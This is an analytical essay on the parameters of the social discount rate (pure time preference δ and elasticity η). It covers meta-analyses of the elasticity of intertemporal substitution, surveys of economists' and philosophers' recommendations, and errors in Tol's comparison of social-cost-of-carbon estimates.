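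The η implied by a set of EIS estimates also depends on whether we average them before or after inverting them. Suppose one study finds an EIS of 0.2 and another finds 0.8. Their average is 0.5, which gives an η of 2. Inverting each estimate first gives η values of 5 and 1.25, which average 3.1. Inverting first always gives a higher result when the estimates are positive and differ. If the two studies measure the same thing and differ only by chance, it makes sense to average first. If they describe different groups of people, an η of 2 understates the average η across the groups.

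If a third study estimates the EIS at −0.1, the average EIS falls to 0.3, which implies an η of 3.3. But the inverse of −0.1 is −10, so the average of the three inverses is about −1.3. Taken literally, this would mean that an extra pound is worth more to the rich than to the poor. Using the median does not help, because inversion reverses the order of the positive estimates but leaves the negative one lowest. The median EIS is 0.2, which implies an η of 5, while the median of the inverses is 1.25. Leaving out the negative study would bring back the selective reporting that Havranek was trying to correct. It is better to pool and correct the EIS estimates first, then invert the result and its confidence interval.

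### Does the correction go too far?

Havranek's method fits a straight line between reported estimates and their standard errors, but selective reporting can make that relationship curved. Suppose the true EIS is 0.3 and journals print only estimates at least twice as large as their standard errors. Studies with a standard error of 0.15 will then report 0.42 on average, and studies with a standard error of 0.5 will report 1.23. A line through those two points has a slope of 2.3 and puts the corrected EIS at 0.07, so a slope of about 2 doesn't prove that the true value is zero. Very precise studies reduce this bias because they can detect an EIS of 0.3 without any selection, and the most precise studies in Havranek's funnel plot do report low values. But most of the very precise estimates probably come from national data, where borrowing limits also pull the estimated EIS towards zero.

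Another distortion may come from studies that reported η instead of the EIS. Havranek converted each of these estimates to 1/η and approximated its standard error, which by the usual formula is the standard error of η divided by η². A study that happens to estimate a low η therefore has both a high EIS and a large standard error, even without selective reporting. Havranek's check with sample sizes largely avoids this problem, since the number of observations does not depend on the estimate. The check gave a smaller β, which just missed statistical significance, and a corrected mean of still only 0.03, with an upper limit of about 0.1.

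Havranek's correction is unusually large. In *Conventional Wisdom, Meta-Analysis, and Research Revision in Economics*, Gechert, Mey and colleagues (2024) compared 24 influential meta-analyses, including Havranek's, and found that correcting for bias typically reduces an effect by 45–60%. Havranek's correction removes nearly all of the overall mean and about three quarters of the mean for household data. Halving both means instead would give an EIS of 0.25 for the whole literature and 0.4 for household data, which correspond to η values of 4 and 2.5. Even someone who thinks Havranek corrected too much therefore has little reason to choose an η of 1.

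Another objection is that the average combines estimates from studies that differ too much. Some studies look at food and others at all spending, some use the return on shares and others the return on government bills, and they assume different utility functions. Havranek allowed for 30 such differences and found that, apart from the choice between household and national data, they mattered much less than selective reporting. His main regression also compares estimates only within the same study. This deals well with differences between studies, but it cannot correct a fault that nearly all of them share. For example, if borrowing limits push most estimates towards zero, adding more estimates will not correct the average.

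### Why financial economists want an EIS above 1

Many models of share prices work only with an EIS above 1. The best known is the long-run risk model that Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron published in 2004 with an EIS of 1.5. In this model the economy's growth rate changes slowly, so bad news about growth lowers expected growth for years. With an EIS above 1, such news lowers share prices, and investors demand a high return for holding shares. If the EIS is below 1, people instead try to save so much more that share prices rise. Shares then protect investors against bad news, and the model cannot explain their high returns. Flynn and colleagues also cite work by Greg Kaplan and Gianluca Violante, who needed an EIS above 1 to explain why households hold so much wealth in assets that are hard to sell.

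A further problem with low values is that they imply high interest rates. With δ at zero and growth at 2%, an EIS of 0.35 implies a safe interest rate of 5.7%, well above the 2% assumed in DICE-2023, whereas an EIS of 1.5 implies 1.3%. Precautionary saving could explain the difference between 5.7% and 2%. If a typical household's consumption varies by about 8% from year to year, the standard correction for uncertain growth lowers the implied rate to 2%. National consumption varies far less than that, but 8% is plausible for a single family that may lose a job or face a large bill.

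An EIS of 1.5 would make η 0.67 and £1 million in a century worth about £266,000 today. But a model that requires a certain value is only as good a reason to believe that value as the rest of the model is credible. Long-run risk models usually also assume a risk aversion of about 10, above the 2 to 7 that Elminejad and colleagues found for finance after correcting for bias. Hardly anyone would give up 30% of their lifetime consumption to learn their economic future early if they could do nothing with the information, but people in Bansal and Yaron's model would give up about that much, according to a calculation by Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki that Kubler and colleagues cite.

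The financial evidence does raise doubts about values near zero. Julian Thimme's literature review *Intertemporal Substitution In Consumption* (2017) concludes that several departures from the standard model favour a considerably higher EIS than the early estimates suggested. Flynn and colleagues propose a test that requires only the direction in which spending moves after an observed shock to expected investment returns, not the slope. Under the usual preferences, people who learn that their investments will do worse cut their spending now if their EIS is below 1 and raise it if their EIS is above 1. The test could therefore show whether the EIS is above or below 1, but it could not distinguish 0.3 from 0.8.

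### Evidence from taxes, mortgages and expectations

Some economists have looked for differences in interest rates that the business cycle does not cause. Gruber (2013), in *A Tax-Based Estimate of the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution*, used differences in how much Americans who earn the same interest keep after tax. He compared the spending of otherwise similar people over two decades and estimated an EIS of 2, which implies an η of 0.5. He called the estimate surprisingly high. The comparison is convincing only if people with different tax rates would otherwise have had the same growth in spending, which is uncertain because tax rates depend on income.

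Evidence from British mortgages points the other way. The interest rate on these loans jumps when the loan passes certain percentages of the home's value, such as 75% or 80%. A couple who want to borrow £205,000 on a £250,000 house could reach the 80% threshold by borrowing £5,000 less. The rate on the whole loan would then be about half a percentage point lower, saving them roughly £1,000 a year. That is a 20% annual return on the £5,000, on top of the ordinary interest they avoid. *Estimating the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution Using Mortgage Notches* (Best, Cloyne and colleagues, 2018) examined more than 550,000 such loans to people who were refinancing and so had already chosen their homes.

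Many borrowers stopped exactly at a threshold, but many did not. In Best and colleagues' simple model, an EIS of 1 would mean that everyone borrowing more than 70% of a home's value borrowed exactly up to a threshold. Some people might not have understood the incentive, so the researchers estimated how common such mistakes were from the number of loans just above each threshold, which no attentive borrower should choose. With this correction, they estimated an EIS of about 0.1. A more realistic model with uncertain income and limited access to cash gave nearly the same estimate.

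This is probably the cleanest evidence on how people respond to an interest rate, but inferring preferences from borrowing still requires a model. The borrowing response alone had an elasticity of around 0.5, and Best and colleagues stress that little can be inferred about the EIS from such a number alone. An EIS of 0.1 means an η of 10. With growth at 2%, a planner who adopted that η would discount at 20% and value £1 million in a century at about 1p. Together, the mortgage and tax estimates are consistent with almost any weight on the far future.

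Surveys of expectations give values in between. *Subjective Intertemporal Substitution* (Crump, Eusepi and colleagues, 2015) used a monthly survey that asks about 1,300 American household heads how much inflation they expect and how much they plan to spend. A person who expects higher inflation faces a lower real interest rate, so differences in expected inflation can take the place of changes in interest rates. The 2021 revision puts the EIS at 0.7–0.8, or about 0.5 after allowing for expected income. Expected income should not matter in the basic Euler equation, yet it did even for households that seemed able to borrow.

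Marenčák and Nghiem (2024), in *Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution in the Euro Area*, applied the same approach to nearly 628,000 answers from six countries and found an elasticity of 0.7–0.8. It averaged 0.72 in Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands, and 0.83 in France, Spain and Italy. This does not fit the earlier finding that people in richer countries shift consumption more. Differences between income groups were also small.

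The high values may come partly from the way Marenčák and Nghiem calculate real spending. They subtract expected inflation from the growth in spending that people report, and then measure how the result varies with expected inflation. Inflation is therefore on both sides of the equation. If people expect to raise their spending in euros by b percentage points for each extra point of inflation, the method gives

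EIS = 1 − b

Someone who always answers "2%" to the question about spending, without thinking about inflation, has a b of zero and so a measured EIS of 1. The estimate of 0.8 means people raised their planned spending by only 0.2 points for each point of inflation. They may be willing to wait for better prices, or they may plan in euros and not adjust for inflation.

Marenčák and Nghiem repeated the analysis using people's answers on whether prices would rise a little or a lot, which reduces the effect of careless numerical answers. The estimated EIS fell only slightly, to between 0.76 and 0.81. This method does not remove the effect of habitual budgeting in euros, so the survey estimates are better read as upper limits than as a reason to drop Havranek's range for asset holders. If the EIS is at most 0.8, η is at least 1.25. The 0.3–0.4 range puts η at 2.5 to 3.3. These values are more defensible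 than 1 for those who want η to follow private behaviour, though the mortgage and tax results make any single figure hard to justify.

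## What economists and philosophers answer when surveyed

Researchers can also ask specialists directly which δ and η a government should use. Drupp and colleagues surveyed economists in 2014 and later put the same questions to philosophers. In a survey published in 2001, Weitzman asked economists only for a single discount rate, so when two of them disagreed, nobody could tell whether they held different ethical views or expected different growth.

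### The economists and the questions

Drupp and colleagues defined potential experts as people who had published on discounting in one of 103 leading economics journals between January 2000 and March 2014. They found 1,019 authors by searching for phrases such as "social discount rate". They then excluded 365 whose articles mentioned discounting only in passing or concerned something else, such as university fees, and another 27 whose email addresses they could not find. Of the remaining 627, 185 (30%) gave numerical answers and 12 sent only comments.

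Respondents had to imagine that an international organisation wanted advice on public projects that affect later generations. It needed single numbers, as global averages for a horizon of more than a century. The questionnaire asked for:

1. the growth rate of real consumption per person
2. the rate of societal pure time preference
3. the elasticity of the marginal utility of consumption
4. the real risk-free interest rate
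5. the percentage weight that the organisation should give to justice towards future generations, with the rest going to forecast returns on financial assets
6. the real social discount rate that the respondent would recommend
7. the lowest and highest rates that the respondent would be comfortable recommending
8. any further comments

The benefits in question 6 are certainty equivalents, meaning an analyst has already replaced each uncertain benefit with an equally good certain sum. The recommended rate should therefore include no allowance for the risk of a particular project. Drupp and colleagues left the Ramsey rule out of the questionnaire so that respondents would not feel their answers had to fit it.

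| | Mean | Median | Most common | Range | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 1.70% | 1.60% | 2% | −2% to 5% | 181 |
| δ | 1.10% | 0.50% | 0% | 0% to 8% | 180 |
| η | 1.35 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 5 | 173 |
| Risk-free interest rate | 2.38% | 2% | 2% | 0% to 6% | 176 |
| Weight on justice | 61.5% | 70% | 50% | 0% to 100% | 182 |
| Recommended discount rate | 2.27% | 2% | 2% | 0% to 10% | 181 |
| Lowest comfortable rate | 1.12% | 1% | 0% | −3% to 8% | 182 |
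| Highest comfortable rate | 4.14% | 3.5% | 3% | 0% to 20% | 183 |

About a quarter of the economists chose zero for δ, and 38% chose something between zero and Stern's 0.1%, but a minority chose rates high enough to pull the mean up to 1.1%. At the median of 0.5%, welfare a century away counts 61% as much as welfare today, and at the mean it counts 33% as much. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, described a "broad consensus" for a zero or near-zero δ, but Drupp and colleagues could not confirm this consensus.

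Most respondents expected growth to continue at roughly its historical pace. Three expected consumption to shrink, and 55 forecast growth below 1.3%, the lowest rate the panel had projected up to 2100. The average interest-rate forecast was a little above the 1.8% a year that government bonds returned worldwide between 1900 and 2016, possibly because some respondents were thinking of riskier investments.

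Question 5 was meant to sort respondents into the prescriptive and descriptive camps, but 80% gave some weight to both justice and financial returns. Only 14% relied entirely on justice and 5% entirely on returns. On the fitted trend, an economist who relied only on returns would recommend a discount rate two percentage points higher than one who relied only on justice.

### A rate that does not follow from its parts

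Under the Ramsey rule, the average answers give a discount rate of 1.10 + 1.35 × 1.70, or about 3.4%. Calculating the rate for each respondent and then averaging gives 3.48%. The same respondents recommended an average rate of 2.27%, 1.2 percentage points lower.

The median answers give a rate of 0.5 + 1 × 1.6, or 2.1%, and the most common answers give 0 + 1 × 2, or exactly 2%. Both are very close to the recommended rate, but when Drupp and colleagues applied the rule to each economist's answers separately, the median was 3%. The results can differ because the median answers to three separate questions need not describe any actual person. Changing just one of the most common answers can double the rate. Someone who answers 0%, 2 and 2% gets 4%, as does someone who answers 2%, 1 and 2%.

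Only 36 economists, about a fifth, recommended exactly the rate that the Ramsey rule gives for their own δ, η and growth forecast. In the 2015 working paper, Drupp and colleagues also found that 47 had recommended the interest rate they expected. Only 35% of respondents matched either the Ramsey rule or their own interest-rate forecast.

The economists' answers were also only weakly related to each other. Under the Ramsey rule, economists whose δ was one percentage point higher would recommend a discount rate one point higher, but in the survey their recommended rate was only 0.34 points higher. For the wealth effect, ηg, the figure was 0.15 points, and η on its own had no significant relationship with the recommended rate. Careless answers would also weaken these relationships, so the results do not prove that respondents rejected the rule. Still, an economist's η is a poor predictor of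 the discount rate they recommend.

### The reasons economists gave

Ninety-seven respondents recommended a lower discount rate than their own parameters implied. They may have applied the standard correction for uncertain growth, but at the average η of 1.35 and a standard deviation of growth of 3.6%, it lowers the rate by only 0.2 percentage points. Drupp and colleagues found that uncertainty of up to this size could explain the answers of seven respondents. To explain all 97, the standard deviation would have to average 11%, far more than the usual estimates. Respondents who feared a depression or another large, lasting loss could justify a bigger reduction.

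Others were thinking of goods that money cannot easily replace. If the supply of manufactured goods doubles while the area of forest stays the same, people will probably pay more for a walk in the woods. An analyst can account for this either by raising the forecast value of the walk or by discounting it at a lower rate. One economist, whose own parameters gave 6%, thought that rate suitable for purely monetary benefits but wanted a rate close to zero for environmental amenities and human lives, and settled on 3%. Another also arrived at 6% but preferred 3% for moral and political reasons, noting that future generations cannot vote.

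A third group wanted rates that decline with the time horizon, and gave a low number because the questionnaire allowed only one. Economists who raised this point recommended rates 0.70 percentage points lower than the rest. The difference was 0.69 points for those who mentioned uncertainty and 0.97 for those who mentioned environmental goods. These figures probably overstate how much each reason mattered. The 2015 working paper reports that respondents who left any comment recommended rates about half a point lower than those who left none, so the commenters may already have differed from the others.

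Some economists recommended a higher discount rate than the Ramsey rule gave them. They often argued that the rate should equal the return that money spent on a project could have earned elsewhere, which they expected to be higher.

### Agreeing on 2% without agreeing on why

Point recommendations ran from 0% to 10%, but 77% of the economists were comfortable with 2%, more than with any other value. Stern's 1.4% was acceptable to 58% of them and Nordhaus's 4.5% to 31%.

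Experts can be comfortable with the same discount rate without agreeing on the reasons for it. The median lower limit was 1% and the median upper limit 3.5%, so 2% falls within most experts' ranges, even if few would choose it for the same reason. Suppose one economist sets δ at 0%, η at 1 and growth at 2%, a second sets δ at 1%, η at 1 and growth at 1%, and a third copies an interest rate forecast. All three recommend 2% and value £1 million two centuries away at £19,100. If they later learn that growth will stop, the first will value it at the full £1 million and the second at about £137,000, while the third will wait to see how interest rates change.

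Drupp and colleagues also report that 92% of economists would be comfortable with a rate somewhere between 1% and 3%. That figure includes anyone whose acceptable range touches the interval, even someone who would accept 3% to 6%. The interval is also far too wide to guide decisions about the distant future. The 77% figure is more useful because a government that must pick one rate can use it to find the one the fewest specialists would object to, but it doesn't help the government decide what to do when the growth forecast changes.

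### The philosophers

Governments have relied almost exclusively on economists for advice on discounting, although economists have no special training in ethics. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) therefore surveyed philosophers for *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. They found 46 people with relevant publications by searching philosophy databases and asking well-known academics for names. Of these, 29 (63%) took part between October 2016 and April 2017. Only 15 gave any numbers, but 28 wrote comments.

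| | Economists: mean / median | Philosophers: mean / median | Philosophers who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 1.1% / 0.5% | 0.9% / 0% | 14 |
| η | 1.35 / 1 | 1.4 / 1.25 | 10 |
| Growth | 1.7% / 1.6% | 1.6% / 1.5% | 10 |
| Risk-free interest rate | 2.4% / 2% | 2.1% / 2.5% | 10 |
| Weight on justice | 61.5% / 70% | 78.5% / 80% | 13 |
| Recommended discount rate | 2.27% / 2% | 2.27% / 2.4% | 11 |

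Nine of the 14 philosophers set δ at zero. The other five must have averaged about 2.5%, which brings the philosophers' mean close to the economists' even though the typical answers differ. Philosophers gave a significantly lower δ and put significantly more weight on justice, but no other difference was statistically significant. With ten or eleven answers, a test can easily miss a real difference, so the two professions may well disagree about η.

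All but one of the 11 philosophers who gave a range would accept a discount rate of 2%. Philosophers and economists agree on the rate partly because their differences on δ and η offset each other. Among the ten philosophers who gave both parameters, the median δ is 0.075% and the median η is 1.25. The economists' medians are 0.5% and 1. If growth is 1.7%, both pairs of medians give a discount rate of about 2.2%. If growth stops, the philosophers' rate falls to 0.075% and the economists' to 0.5%. A benefit of £1 million two centuries away would then be worth £861,000 today at the philosophers' rate and £369,000 at the economists'.

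The philosophers did not follow the Ramsey rule any more closely than the economists did. In an earlier version of the study, *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues report that 22% of philosophers and 21% of economists recommended the rate that their own components implied. The philosophers' deviations from the implied rate went in both directions and roughly cancelled out, whereas the economists' recommendations were mostly below it. Half of the philosophers recommended a rate equal to their own forecast of the interest rate, compared with 27% of the economists, which is surprising because the philosophers gave market returns so little weight. With so few answers, this may be a coincidence, or some people may have entered the same round number twice.

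### Different repairs to the same formula

Economists who were unhappy with the formula usually wanted to add something to it, such as uncertainty, environmental scarcity or differences between rich and poor. Philosophers more often doubted that a sum of discounted welfare could express what one generation owes another.

One philosopher set δ at zero for wrongful harm to future people, including climate damage, and at 3% for everything else. Another would discount benefits to people better off than we are but not benefits to people worse off. This philosopher recommended rank-discounted utilitarianism, which weights a generation by how well off it is compared with other generations, not by its date. An economist also rejected both a zero and a positive δ, objecting that zero may require sacrifices from the present generation even if it is the worst off.

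A third philosopher would begin by discounting at 5% a year to reflect growth, but would never let future welfare count for less than one ten-thousandth of present welfare. At a steady 5%, the weight would reach that minimum after about 190 years. Most effects on the distant future would still be too small to influence policy, but preventing human extinction could influence it, because one ten-thousandth of the welfare in a very long future is still enormous.

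Some respondents would not begin with a discount rate. One philosopher would approve a project if the present generation owed the benefit to later ones and could not provide it more cheaply in another way. One economist suggested first setting physical limits on, for example, climate change and species loss, then using discounting only to choose between options within those limits.

### Climate policy from the two sets of answers

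Nesje and colleagues ran the philosophers' values of δ and η through a version of the DICE model updated with newer climate science and damage estimates, then compared the results with earlier runs that used the economists' values. The model calculates the best path of emissions and the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide.

| | δ | η | Cost per ton in 2020 | Warming by 2100 |
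|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' median parameters | 0.5% | 1 | $227 | 1.4°C |
| Philosophers' median parameters | 0.075% | 1.25 | $219 | 1.4°C |
| Median of the economists' paths | varies over time | varies over time | $130 | 1.8°C |
| Median of the philosophers' paths | 0% | 2 | $112 | 1.8°C |

For the first two rows, the researchers took the median of each parameter and ran the model once. For the last two, they ran the model for each respondent and took the median of the resulting paths. The second method cuts the cost of carbon almost in half.

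The net discount rate on climate damages, δ + (η − 1)g, explains most of the pattern. With growth g at 2%, the rate is 0.5% for the economists' median parameters and about 0.6% for the philosophers', so the carbon costs are nearly the same. With δ = 0 and η = 2, the rate is 2% and the cost is much lower. The formula is only approximate because growth in DICE is not constant.

Nobody in the survey held the philosophers' median view, but three philosophers held the view behind the median path (δ = 0, η = 2). Six of the ten philosophers' runs kept warming below 2°C at the end of the century. The two professions' medians are very close whichever method one uses, but individual philosophers disagree a good deal about how much warming to accept.

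### People who refused to give a number

Fourteen of the 29 philosophers gave no numbers. Some felt they did not know enough economics, and others objected to the exercise. One refused to answer because the questions presupposed "a false and misleading way of thinking about long-term problems". Another doubted that any single discount rate could be ethically defensible. A third wanted researchers to show decision-makers several scenarios with different rates and explain what each assumed.

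The philosophers' average of 2.27% comes from 11 people who were willing to work with a discount rate, and leaves out those who thought the idea mistaken. Nesje and colleagues compared the philosophers who gave numbers with those who did not, and found no differences by gender, location, seniority or academic age. But none of those traits shows whether someone objects to the framework, which is the difference that matters here. The team printed the comments at length and gave them more weight than the numbers.

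Economists were more willing to answer than philosophers, though some also doubted the exercise. One called the search for a single discount rate "deeply flawed". Another completed the form but warned that readers would repeat the numbers without the caveats.

### Checks for missing answers

Seventy per cent of the economists gave no numbers, so the results could be misleading if those economists think differently from the rest. Drupp and colleagues picked 60 non-respondents at random and followed up with them by email and telephone. Fourteen gave numbers, with a median recommended rate of 2%, the same as in the main survey, and a mean of 2.02%.

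Europeans were more likely than others to reply to the survey, and they recommended a lower rate, averaging 1.91% compared with 2.60% for everyone else. Weighting Europeans by their share of the 627 people contacted would raise the overall mean by less than 0.1 percentage points. Environmental economists were also more likely to reply, but their recommendations did not differ significantly from those of other economists.

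The recommended rate therefore looks fairly safe from this kind of bias. The value of δ looks less so:

| | Median δ | Median η | Median recommended rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 who answered the first email | 0.38% | 1.5 | 2% |
| 127 who answered later | 0.90% | 1 | 2% |
| 14 pursued non-respondents | 1% | 1 | 2% |

If people who needed a reminder resemble those who never replied, the median δ for the whole profession is closer to 1% than to 0.5%. However, the difference between early and late respondents is no longer significant when Drupp and colleagues split the respondents into two equal halves by date. Still, a government using the survey's 0.5% should treat it as a rough figure.

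The results also depend on who counts as an expert. The search included co-authors who may have known little about discounting, and it missed people who published in lower-ranked journals, which probably left out many researchers in developing countries. A stricter definition would have given different results. Of the 13 prominent economists who had advised the US Environmental Protection Agency on discounting in 2012, 11 gave numbers in the survey. Their median recommendation was 3%, one percentage point higher than the median for all respondents, and their median η was 1.5.

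### Ethics, forecasts or habit?

Respondents' comments show that they often interpreted the same question differently. For δ, one economist gave 0.2% as the risk of a catastrophe, and another gave 1% as an admittedly crude way of putting less weight on very long-range forecasts. One philosopher gave an estimate of how people actually behave. The average includes all three answers, though none was based on the view that later welfare matters less in itself.

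Answers on η were at least as mixed. One economist thought about aversion to inequality. Another used an estimate by Vissing-Jorgensen and Attanasio from an Epstein–Zin model, and added that it did not measure inequality aversion. Part of the survey evidence on η therefore comes from the same studies of behaviour that Havranek pooled, or closely related ones, so it is not an independent check on them. A third economist took η to be the percentage rise in utility from a 1% rise in consumption, and answered zero because more consumption no longer seems to make Americans happier. In the Ramsey rule, an η of zero means the opposite of what this economist intended, because it makes an extra pound worth as much to the rich as to the poor.

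Some respondents were guessing. One economist had no opinion on η, and another described their numbers as more or less random values from the literature. A third gave "somewhat arbitrary answers" so as not to be unkind. One respondent called a 2% growth rate unimaginative but plausible-sounding.

The answers may reflect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. The most common answer was 2% for growth, the interest rate and the recommended discount rate, and an η of 1 is the textbook case of logarithmic utility. Drupp and colleagues say their median η of 1 gives some support to the usual assumption of logarithmic utility, but it cannot do so if respondents chose 1 because it is the usual assumption.

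The order of the questions may also have influenced the answers. One economist complained that asking for the components first encourages respondents to make the final rate consistent with them, and suggested starting with the recommended rate. Any such effect was weak, because four fifths of the economists gave inconsistent answers. Asking in the other order would probably have shown an even larger mismatch. Haste does not seem to explain the mismatch either. Drupp and colleagues report that respondents whose answers fitted the Ramsey rule spent about as long on the online form as the others.

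The team also considered that some experts might exaggerate to influence policy, or that they might all think alike, and replied that a sample this large should limit both problems. This is convincing for exaggeration, at least if one uses the median, which a few extreme answers barely move. But a larger sample does not correct for shared habits, such as a convention that most economists may have learned as students.

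### Why ask experts at all?

Several respondents doubted that academics' answers should determine δ and η. One economist wrote that economists have "very little special expertise" in knowing the right number, and wanted a public process in which people could see the consequences of different choices before settling on one. A philosopher proposed groups of experts, policymakers and citizens, followed by a public consultation.

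Drupp and colleagues reply that specialists have spent far longer on these questions than the general public, and that governments already take their advice. A survey of nearly 200 people at least shows whether the views of a government's chosen advisers are typical of specialists. The team also sees expert opinion as a supplement to other evidence on public preferences.

The survey of philosophers answers part of the objection, but one participant thought that many philosophers misunderstand what discount rates do in economic models. Some of their disagreement with economists might disappear if they knew the models better, and any agreement might be "poorly informed agreement" that gives economists' recommendations more authority than they deserve. This participant wanted to ask people about explicit trade-offs instead, much as Venmans and Groom later did with students. Such questions would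 avoid the misreadings of η, because respondents wouldn't need to know what an elasticity is.

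## The surveys and meta-analyses compared in one model of carbon costs

A low δ can offset a high η, so it is hard to tell from these parameters alone how far apart the surveys and the meta-analyses are. The social cost of carbon gives a common scale for comparing them. Much of the damage from a tonne of emissions comes in later centuries, so its present value depends heavily on both parameters.

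Tol (2025), in *Meta-emulation*, used this scale to compare the surveys with the meta-analyses. He estimated how published carbon costs vary with the δ and η used to calculate them, then calculated what those costs would have been with other values, without running a climate model for each set of parameters. He concluded that studies of carbon costs have assumed too much impatience and so reported costs that are too low.

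The surveys support that conclusion. In Tol's results, the experiments on private impatience seem to support it even more strongly, but they should count against it, and he probably misread their units.

### How the method works

Tol converted 14,152 estimates from 446 papers to the cost, in 2024 dollars, of emitting a tonne of carbon in 2025. A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so $100 per tonne of carbon is about $27 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The most common estimates lie between $75 and $100 per tonne of carbon, but a long tail of high estimates raises the mean to about $400.

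Tol (2024) describes how the estimates are weighted in *Database for the meta-analysis of the social cost of carbon (v2026.1)*. An estimate gets more weight if its authors favour it, if the paper passed peer review, and if the method and scenario are sound. Estimates above $1,594 get less weight the higher they are, and those above $11,571 get none.

The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate how the cost changes with δ and η. Ordinary regression does this for the average. Tol used quantile regression, which does it for a chosen point in the distribution, such as the median or the 95th percentile. He also allowed for the year of publication and the assumed damage from 2.5°C of warming.
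2. For each possible value of δ or η, compare how often it occurs in the carbon literature with how often it occurs in a survey or meta-analysis.
3. Multiply the differences by the estimated effect and add the result to the observed cost.

For a single parameter, this gives

new cost = old cost + β × Σ (Pₛ − Fₛ) Xₛ

where Xₛ is a possible value of the parameter, Fₛ is its share in the carbon literature, Pₛ is its share in the other source, and β is the slope from the first step. Tol prints the two shares the other way round, as F − P. Since β is negative, that would make a lower δ reduce the cost of carbon. His results have the right sign, so this is probably just a printing slip.

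The sum in the formula is the source's average minus the literature's average, so the shape of the distribution makes no difference. A survey in which everyone answers 1% has the same effect as one in which half answer 0% and half answer 2%. For the same reason, we can work backwards from any of Tol's results to the average he must have used.

### How strongly the cost depends on δ and η

| Point in the distribution | Effect of one percentage point more δ | Effect of one unit more η |
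|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −$11 | −$15 |
| 20th percentile | −$23 | −$20 |
| Median | −$66 | −$76 |
| 80th percentile | −$215 | −$146 |
| 95th percentile | −$329 | −$116 |
| Mean | −$206 | −$139 |

High estimates are far more sensitive than low ones. Tol attributes this to low discount rates giving more weight to the distant future, which is also more uncertain. The figure of $116 for η at the 95th percentile has a standard error of $276, so it could easily be zero or much larger.

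For comparison, the median rises by $20 if 2.5°C of warming costs an extra 1% of world output. A one-point change in δ therefore affects the median about as much as a change of more than three percentage points in the assumed damage.

The ratio of the two slopes at the median is plausible. Under the Ramsey rule, raising η by one unit raises the discount rate by the growth rate g, while raising δ by one percentage point raises it by one point. The slope for η divided by the slope for δ should therefore be close to the growth rate in per cent. It is 76/66, or about 1.15, a reasonable average for scenarios in which growth slows over the coming centuries.

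Tol's regression for the mean calculates its slopes from only 902 of the database's 14,152 estimates, about 6%, presumably because most estimates lack at least one of the assumptions it needs. Together, δ, η, damage and publication year explain 12% of the variation in those 902 estimates. The slopes also come from comparing different studies, and an economist who picks an unusually low δ may have made other choices that raise the estimated cost.

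Tol's database has since grown to 14,884 estimates from 528 papers. The added papers report an average of $629 per tonne, compared with $400 for the older ones, so rerunning the regressions could change the slopes.

### What Tol found

The table shows how the median cost changes when a source's values of δ, η or both replace those in the carbon literature.

| Source | δ only | η only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
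| Survey of economists | +$21 | no significant change | +$29 |
| Survey of philosophers | +$56 | no significant change | +$49 |
| Meta-analyses (experiments for δ, EIS estimates for η) | +$90 | −$52 | −$5 |

Both surveys roughly agree with the carbon literature on η, but Havranek's EIS data imply a higher η, which lowers the carbon cost by $14 at the 20th percentile and $94 at the 90th. All three sources seem to imply that the literature's δ is too high. A lower δ raises the carbon cost, and the effect is again largest among the high estimates. The economists' δ adds $3 at the 5th percentile and $104 at the 95th.

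On these figures, the effects of the two meta-analyses almost cancel out, since low measured impatience offsets a high η. This is surprising because the experiments found impatience far above any rate proposed for public decisions.

### A rate of 33% that became less than 1%

Matousek and colleagues give discount rates as fractions, so 0.33 means 33% a year. Their mean rate is 0.80 before they correct for selective reporting and 0.33 afterwards. Misreading these numbers as percentages would put both rates below 1% a year.

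Tol's results are consistent with that mistake. His appendix regressions imply that δ averages about 1.5% in the carbon literature. At $66 per percentage point, an increase of $90 requires a source with an average δ of about 0.1%, which is 1.4 points lower. He also gives the effect as $45, which requires an average of about 0.8%, close to the uncorrected mean of 0.80 if that is read as a percentage. These figures don't prove how the mistake happened, but the sign of the result must be wrong, because the experiments would raise the cost of carbon only if their average δ were below the literature's 1.5%, and their lowest corrected mean is 15%.

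With the right units, the formula gives an implausible result. Raising the rate of time preference from 1.5% to 33% would lower the median by about $2,070, far more than the whole cost in most studies. More impatience makes future damage count for less, but it does not turn the damage into a benefit of that size. A climate model would give a cost close to zero, because at 33% a year a dollar of damage twenty years from now counts for a third of a cent.

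Tol justifies using the experiments on the grounds that incomes hardly grow over their short horizons, so the measured rate should be nearly all δ. He also acknowledges that the experiments concern private decisions. Borrowing costs and the other influences on the experiments are good reasons to leave the 33% out of a social discount rate. Whether or not it is included, the experiments don't support the claim that the carbon literature uses too high a δ.

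### Where is the peak in the EIS data?

A second oddity concerns η. Tol describes the EIS data as fairly flat, with a peak at linear utility. If utility is linear, an extra pound is worth the same to rich and poor, so η is 0 and the EIS is infinite. Havranek's most precise estimates are near the opposite extreme, an EIS of zero.

Tol finds that the cost of carbon falls by $52. At $76 per unit of η, this means that he raised η by about 0.7, from the literature's rough value of 1.3 to 2.0, which is the inverse of the uncorrected mean EIS of 0.5. Plotting the EIS itself instead of its inverse would produce a peak near zero, but the average would then be about 0.5 and the cost of carbon would rise.

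So the sign of this result is right, whatever explains the peak. About a fifth of the published EIS estimates are not positive, and their inverses make no sense as values of η. Tol does not say how he handled them. If he set η to zero in these cases, they would cluster at linear utility. He also swaps the two meta-analyses when he introduces the graphs, citing the EIS study for δ and the experiments for η, but he cites them correctly in the results.

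The size of the effect depends on whether one corrects for selective reporting. Havranek's corrected range for asset holders implies an η of 2.5 to 3.3. With Tol's slope, that lowers the median by roughly $90 to $150, two or three times his figure. This drop is as large as the most common estimates of the cost itself, so the linear formula is unreliable at these values of η. For the fully corrected EIS of about zero, the formula gives no finite answer.

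### Two figures for the same effect

The experimental data raise the median by $90 when Tol changes δ alone, but he uses $45 when he adds this effect to that of the EIS data. Together, the two meta-analyses lower the median by about $7 if the effect is $45 but raise it by $38 if the effect is $90.

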